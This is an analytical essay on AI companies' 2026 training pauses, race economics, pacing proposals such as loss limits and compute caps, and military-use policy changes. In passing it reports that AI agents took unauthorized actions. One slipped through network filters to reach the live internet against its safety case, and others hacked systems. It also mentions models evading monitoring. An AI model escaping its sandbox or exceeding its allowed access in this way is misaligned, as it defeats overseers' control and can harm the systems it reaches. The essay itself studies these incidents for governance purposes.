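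OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident and later announced it on August 18. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while engineers tested the research environments for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI gave no start date for that run and was using smaller ones to check how its models behaved. This hold is closer to a conditional pause than the two-week pause was, because its end depended on evidence.

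The September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and later halted all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. OpenAI dates the whole pause from September 20 to October 1, so the general halt was probably shorter than eleven days.

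Publicity may also have played a part. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

### Whether rivals matched them

At first Anthropic publicly argued, on August 14, that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI made its announcement four days later, and Axios called it "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

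At the start of September, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitoring system. The company also suspended hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

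These pauses followed incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July, so they probably began before OpenAI announced its own pause. If so, Anthropic didn't copy the decision to pause, though OpenAI's example may have encouraged it to publish what it had done. The two companies also acted more alike than their August statements suggested. Anthropic had denied needing a general pause, which didn't rule out a partial one, and it stopped some of the same kind of training as OpenAI for much the same purpose.

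Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, this began in April, well before the July disclosures. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. Hardly anyone outside the company could see this expensive step, which counts against the claim that companies take such steps only when an accident forces them.

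The delay Anthropic revealed on November 30 is even stronger evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, which he called very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

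The earlier estimate for a month's delay to every later model supports him. On the same assumptions, a six-week delay would cost a company about 7.7% of its planned revenue, and an eleven-day delay about 2.1%. Both figures are probably too high, because engineers can often make up lost time.

Anthropic argued in February that holding back alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reports a similar warning from the company in June, that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. Yet Anthropic then delayed its own model without any public sign that a rival would do the same. The delay is compatible with the warnings if a short delay wouldn't let rivals take the lead but a long one would. Amodei still calls a general stop "infeasible and undesirable".

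The delay is the closest Anthropic has come to the pause that Mowshowitz doubted it would make, although whether six weeks counts as "extended" is debatable. The evidence for the delay is Anthropic's own account, in an essay that asks for laws to slow the whole industry. OpenAI responded by proposing shared rules, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes no new pause.

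There is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI paused training, even though Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

### Accidents and competition

Competition helped spread the promise to pause, at least in written policies and while it required little of companies. But companies adopted the promise without having seen it work. Anthropic never paused under its original policy, and it withdrew the promise before any rival had acted on a similar one. OpenAI acted on its own version less than six months after Anthropic's withdrawal.

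Competition may have contributed to the August pause. If OpenAI partly copied its 2023 framework from Anthropic's, that copying helped cause an expensive decision in 2026, after Anthropic had abandoned its own promise. But the Hugging Face accident had already made OpenAI stop some work weeks before Astra crossed the framework's threshold. The framework probably made the August pause broader and easier to justify inside the company, but the accident made some pause likely even without the framework.

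Accidents also solve the problem Anthropic had with its thresholds, which was that experts can argue for months about whether a model knows enough biology to be dangerous. Nobody at OpenAI could dispute that an agent had reached the internet, contrary to an assumption in the safety case. An accident also raises h in the adoption rule, because a company that has just broken into another company's systems has a lot to lose from doing it again. The pauses that followed were short and partial, so each company risked losing far less business than in the rule's example of a full pause.

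Pressure from employees is another possible cause of the pauses. After the summer's accidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to ask the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. It can't be why OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the break-in, and OpenAI didn't cite it in its August statement. But both companies endorsed the letter within hours and compete for the kind of people who signed it. Competition for staff may therefore have influenced how long the pauses lasted and how openly the companies described them.

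Secrecy limited further copying. By early August, Anthropic had probably paused some of its training, but it hadn't told the public. OpenAI could not count on a pause it didn't know about, and employees elsewhere couldn't ask their own companies to match it. If Anthropic had announced its pause in July, OpenAI would have had less reason to fear losing ground, and Google and Meta would have had to explain why they were carrying on.

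Pauses that follow accidents also tend to end once the company has fixed the specific fault. OpenAI's September escape happened about a month after the company announced the two-week pause and the new safeguards. At the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

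Waiting for an accident is much worse for some dangers than for others. An agent that escapes from a test may do only limited damage, which gives its developer a chance to stop and fix the problem. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon may give the developer no such chance, and Anthropic wrote its original thresholds partly for that case.

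## Restraint that depends on rivals: a model of the race and proposals for common limits

Most of the pauses of 2026 lasted only a few weeks. Competition would make a longer slowdown hard to sustain, so people at both leading companies now talk about slowing down together. Anthropic says it can't commit to its strictest recommendations alone, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits that all developers would share. An economic model from November 2026 estimates how much more a shared slowdown would achieve than restraint by one developer.

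### What a month's delay is worth to one developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing to devote to making its AI more capable. A larger share gets it to the end of the period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Going slower usually lowers the risk in this model because safety research has more time to build up before each new level of capability.

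Gan measures danger by *cumulative hazard*, H, which adds up the risk of every month in the period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% probability for developers racing at full speed, which corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Suppose one developer considers finishing a month later. If all N developers did the same, cumulative hazard would fall by an amount V, but a developer that waits alone reduces it by only V/N. Waiting also has two costs. The developer's profits arrive a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it k(N − 1)q/N, where k measures how much an early finish improves its odds and q is the prize's share of the industry's value. The delay is worthwhile only if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

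V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)q

Gan models three developers, with a discount rate of 0.25% a month, k = 0.075 and q = 0.5. At this value of k, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The right-hand side is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes and the delay cuts the hazard by the full V. The delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%.

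A month's delay that lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 74% would cut cumulative hazard by about 3.9%, which is between 0.25% and 8.3%. A racing developer would therefore refuse the delay, but the same developer would accept it as part of a common rule.

The results also depend on the number of developers. The threshold is 5.0% a month with two developers and 10.6% with four. If they race, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two and 81% with four.

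### One developer against all of them

| Who slows down | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer | 0.06%; its two rivals 35% | 69 months; its rivals about 20 | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no such cap | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

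A single developer that slows to the common pace achieves about 27% of what the common rule would, but its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred under Gan's formula. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, because each now has a nearly even chance of winning and gains a little less from getting further ahead.

This result bears on Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint makes everyone safer, though much less than a common rule would. But the model assumes that all developers put 5% of their computing into safety and are equally dangerous at the same speed. It therefore leaves out Anthropic's greatest fear, that a careful company would fall behind and no longer be able to do useful safety research on the best models.

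Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace wouldn't hold, because each developer could gain by speeding up again. Under the adoption rule, a pause by all five companies was stable, but that was because the invented figures assumed that a company lost no business by pausing once every rival had paused. If a company could instead win customers by secretly continuing, d(n) would stay high even after all its rivals stopped, and the pause might collapse.

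In the race model, developers would slow down without any rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead and all would choose the common pace. Releasing an AI model's weights is a much weaker step, since it needn't reveal how the developer trained the model. Gan adds that real releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

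### How far to trust the figures

Gan took several inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the value of k that would make racing developers spend 50% of their computing on capability research. The 8.3% is therefore how strongly competition would have to push companies if they behaved as Gan assumes, not a measurement of how strongly it does push them.

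The results are weaker if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of k reproduces the assumed behavior. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5% to 10%, although they aren't specifically about a full-speed race.

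Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the developers can't respond to danger by doing more safety research. In a separate calculation, Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. Racing developers then spend 75% of their computing on capability research, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would cut the risk to 4%. This is a reason to doubt that an agreement covering only controls and audits, such as the White House accord, would slow developers down.

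The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race. A company that moved chips from research to running ChatGPT or Claude would have more to sell, so it may lose less from restraint than Gan calculates. The figures are best treated as an illustration. The finding that restraint by one developer achieves much less than restraint by all of them is more reliable, and it also holds in Gan's calculations for milder restraint.

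### What rivals know about each other

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether developers should be able to see each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. Teams take less care when being first is worth more. The danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities.

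*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests the opposite. It studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. As Gan summarizes it, racing can go on forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

The two results are compatible if the effect of openness depends on whether companies can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of care once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. Companies that deal with each other for years can also use the information to check that a rival is still holding back, and speed up if it isn't. AI developers are more like these companies, so openness about progress probably helps restraint more than it hurts. But a company that learns it is narrowly behind may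 still cut corners.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

A competitor-contingent commitment builds this kind of response into a company's policy. Anthropic lists three in an appendix to its policy. The weakest is to try to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost, and it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything. The other two do require delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

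One of the two promises applies when Anthropic is ahead. If it has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models if necessary.

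Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing." The second promise is especially hard to trigger because it depends on "every" rival. Suppose each rival has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it is careful. The chance that all of them can is 64% with two rivals and 41% with four. The promise also wouldn't bind Anthropic if one rival were safe but secretive.

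Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether a promise applies and will have to use its judgment. Published risk reports would help, especially if outside reviewers had seen the full versions. Anthropic plans to have its own reports reviewed this way, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements. But two companies may have very different ideas of what makes a strong safety argument. Anthropic would prefer that independent third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

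Gan's model can't show whether conditional promises of restraint work, because the developers in it choose a pace once and never react to each other. In practice, such a promise could deter a rival from speeding up, but only if the rival expects Anthropic to notice. It would also help if several companies made the same promise in terms an outsider could check.

### From a letter to a waiting period

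The employees' Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, as quoted by Lifland and colleagues, asked for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but it didn't say how much to slow down or when. Months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still complained that "no one knows what that means" and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody worked out a good one.

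Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, was only a little more specific. He proposed embedded evaluators, then joint work by industry and democratic governments to control the pace of AI, and finally coordination with China. In his second essay, he listed five principles for legislation. Three concern assessment and inspection, and the other two are a speed limit on AI that improves itself and general pacing of the frontier.

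The speed limit is a waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's suggestion that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version on its own.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. Research continues during the delay, so the company can make up most of the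 lost time.

These are rough forecasts by someone who wants a much longer slowdown, but they show why the cost of a safety practice is a poor guide to its value. Delaying a training run may be expensive and attract attention yet barely slow progress, whereas a rule about how employees use a new model may slow it more, even though outsiders can hardly see it.

### A limit on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On his scale, a loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%.

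*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki says he expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

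Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since. Crossing a window 0.02 wide would take 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves developers little time to negotiate each limit.

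The disclosure is a good example of a practice spreading. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's loss curve, and said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that he was "responding in kind". Companies rarely credit a rival so openly, and no law or accident explains the timing. However, publishing a graph is easier than obeying a limit, and the limit is still only a proposal.

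### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit development. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's own score for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

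Developers could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a company could, with almost no downside, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that contain a Z. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler ones might be impossible to tell apart from ordinary changes in method.

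Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Both companies paused reinforcement learning in the summer. A limit that led companies to do more of it could make similar incidents more likely.

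Along with loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would fill the gap his comparison exposes, but each is harder to define than loss, so companies would have more to disagree about.

Even if developers report loss honestly, their figures for loss per token may not be comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Developers could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily prepare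 a shared set of test texts.

A more serious concern is that companies could keep discovering better training methods while they waited and use them all at once when the limit rose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit, arguing that a temporary delay is useful and that companies could improve an incomplete standard over time. They would add a limit on research into better methods and want an outside party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide for.

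### Secret cheating

A developer gains most from breaking a limit when everyone else obeys it. By Gan's figures, getting three months ahead of two obedient rivals would raise a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to about 38%, and getting a year ahead would raise it to 55%. Rivals that discover cheating quickly can respond before the lead grows large.

The most detailed plan for detecting it, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), relies on tracking how companies use their computing power. Each company would log every job its chips ran, including how long it took, who started it and which model it used. The company would then publish the share of its computing that went to capability research, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Developers would agree to keep that share below a cap and use the remaining chips for customers and safety research.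 This shared cap is close to the common rule in Gan's model.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't be reliable in a real slowdown, because a company could, for instance, have reason to describe capability research as something else. They think additional checks could let auditors keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive them, but nobody has tested this on a developer that wanted to cheat.

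In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Gan's formula gives a similar answer. Cutting the share to 15% from 66%, the starting point in one of Dean and Larsen's examples, would lengthen Gan's period by about nine months. The delay is modest for such a deep cut because Gan assumes a company has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace.

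### Chinese developers

Gan's model leaves out foreign competition, which is the most common objection in the United States to slowing down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead over China, and that the US therefore probably needs an international agreement. His group would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

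They agree more about a moderate slowdown. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers the China objection by saying the US has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills in Congress for this purpose. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

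That last reply is plausible, because some Chinese companies train heavily on answers from American models, but the effect would only make the American lead last longer. If the US were three months ahead and stopped completely, Chinese developers working at half their previous speed would catch up in six months. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up less of the lead than a full stop, because American developers could still train models and do research with their older ones. A slowdown lasting years would need China's cooperation.

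### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly may be breaking the law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and the companies settled. The carmakers had presented their agreement as cooperation on a public problem, so good intentions may not protect AI developers from a similar suit.

Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standards work get a "rule of reason" review. In such a review, a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Gan would distinguish standards on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting those standards would be harmless. Under a common rule, customers would get more computing now but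 wait longer for better models. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to work out whether they would be better off.

Antitrust law mainly restricts agreements between companies, so a developer is allowed to slow down on its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that developers could adopt individually, and Anthropic's conditional promises are also its own policy. But the more a promise depends on what rivals do, the more it may look like an invitation to make a deal. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would avoid most of this risk, because developers would be obeying a law instead of bargaining with each other.

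## How companies loosen restrictions one after another

Companies can copy each other in dropping restrictions as well as in adopting them. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each removed a rule against military use of their AI. Over roughly the same period, three developers added clauses to their safety frameworks that let them weaken safeguards that rivals lack. These changes are partly explained by rivals' behavior, government pressure and faults in the old rules.

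### Why one change makes the next easier

The adoption rule also works in reverse. When a rival drops a limit, a company that keeps it loses more business, so d(n) rises. p(n) falls because the company would face less criticism for dropping a limit that fewer competitors still have.

In an invented example, five developers all refuse military work, but some care about the refusal more than others. Each time one drops the limit, each remaining developer loses 5 points of business, and its penalty for dropping the limit too falls by 1.8 points (0.9 × 2, as in the earlier examples). The net benefit of keeping the limit therefore falls by 6.8 points.

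| Developer | Net benefit if all rivals keep the limit | Rivals that have dropped it | Net benefit now | Keeps the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| B | 5 | 1 | −1.8 | No |
| C | 12 | 2 | −1.6 | No |
| D | 18 | 3 | −2.4 | No |
| E | 30 | 4 | 2.8 | Yes |

If A had kept the limit, B, C and D would have kept it too. E still refuses to drop the limit, but the decision is close, and a customer that could impose even a small extra penalty might persuade E to drop it.

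Companies could also loosen restrictions one after another without influencing each other, for instance if one large customer demanded the change from all of them. A claim that a company followed a rival's example should rest on evidence that it acted after the rival, that the rival's change made the old limit harder to keep, and that the company probably would not have acted at that time anyway.

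### Three changes on military use

Google's limit was the oldest of the three. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that in 2018, after an outcry over Google's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

OpenAI was the first of the three to loosen its rule. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy still told customers not to harm others or "develop or use weapons", but it dropped the military ban. OpenAI didn't announce the change, which The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The company said it had wanted a clearer policy. It was already working with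 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it told Verdict that the old wording left doubt about whether such work was allowed.

There is no sign that OpenAI was following a rival when it made this change, since Google's pledge and Meta's ban were both still in force. OpenAI may have wanted defense contracts.

Meta followed on November 4, 2024. It made its Llama models available to more than a dozen agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Meta's head of global affairs, Clegg (2024), argued that American open models had to stay ahead of China's, but he did not mention OpenAI.

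Meta made its decision the day before the presidential election, so a change of government can't explain it. On November 1, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an earlier Llama model despite Meta's ban. That news may have affected the timing, but Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in three days. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anthropic also began offering Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies around this time, probably too soon for either company to have copied the other. OpenAI's earlier change may have made Meta's less embarrassing, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced Meta in any other way.

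Google removed its pledge on February 4, 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead in AI. Google replaced the prohibitions with promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks, so it could now consider weapons projects case by case.

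Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. A Google spokesperson said in an article carried by Common Dreams (2025) that the company had been working on the changes for much longer. If so, the new government was not the original cause, and the decisions of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2024 are more likely to have played a part. But Google had an obvious reason to deny that it was courting the president. The case that a rival influenced the decision is stronger for Google than for Meta, though Google mentioned competition between countries, not companies.

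### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had also relaxed its rules for the military before it refused to go further. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

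In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

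Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. This is unusually direct evidence of how rivals' behavior weakens a company's limits, because the customer itself used the other vendors' lack of objections as an argument.

Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage sensitive military systems. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

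Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The punishment therefore threatened to make keeping the limit at least ten times as expensive as losing the contract alone. In a normal race to the bottom, rivals take a careful company's customers, but here the government also tried to drive away customers who had no objection to the limit.

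### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the designation. It said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

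Outsiders had trouble confirming this. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, told his staff in a memo that the safety measures OpenAI had reportedly agreed to were "safety theater".

Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in late April covering "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that, according to a source, the parties agreed Google's models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no veto. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's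 request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. xAI also has an agreement for classified use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

The wording of Anthropic's two limits spread even as Anthropic was punished for insisting on them. OpenAI adopted similar language within hours, and Google's reported terms mention both subjects. Google seems to have adopted the limits in form only, because it apparently can't refuse a lawful use it considers dangerous. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it may still be able to enforce its limits through the model's safeguards.

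The government was probably the main cause of the looser terms, because it had demanded them from every vendor since January. But rivals that accepted the terms made the demand easier to enforce. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, considered it a priority not to depend on a single vendor. Once OpenAI and xAI had signed, the Pentagon would still have suppliers if Google refused. Google had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it may have feared the government as much as it feared losing business.

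Protest had less effect than in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven and the company gave up the contract. This time, more than 560 employees published a letter urging Google to refuse a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, and news of the agreement broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The drop in signatures fits the idea that each later change draws less criticism. However, employees who didn't sign may have feared for their jobs or thought a letter was useless, rather than come to accept military work.

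### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That message is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

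The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, when it reviewed a separate order under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

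For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin rejected the wider ban covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Other developers don't yet know how severely the government may punish a company for keeping a limit.

The government's side has a reasonable argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. One Pentagon official said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could not rely on such an arrangement. But this is a reason to choose another supplier. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do that, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon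 was free to switch.

### What companies gained by holding on

Besides the burst of downloads, Anthropic's refusal won it support from employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities. If Amodei is right that a company's reputation helps it recruit, Anthropic needs to impress people like them.

The refusal also hurt Anthropic less than the company had feared. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for some government work. But the March injunction limited the damage, and the government still wanted Anthropic's best model, Mythos. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Having something the government couldn't easily get elsewhere helped protect Anthropic,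 and a developer with an ordinary model would have had less protection.

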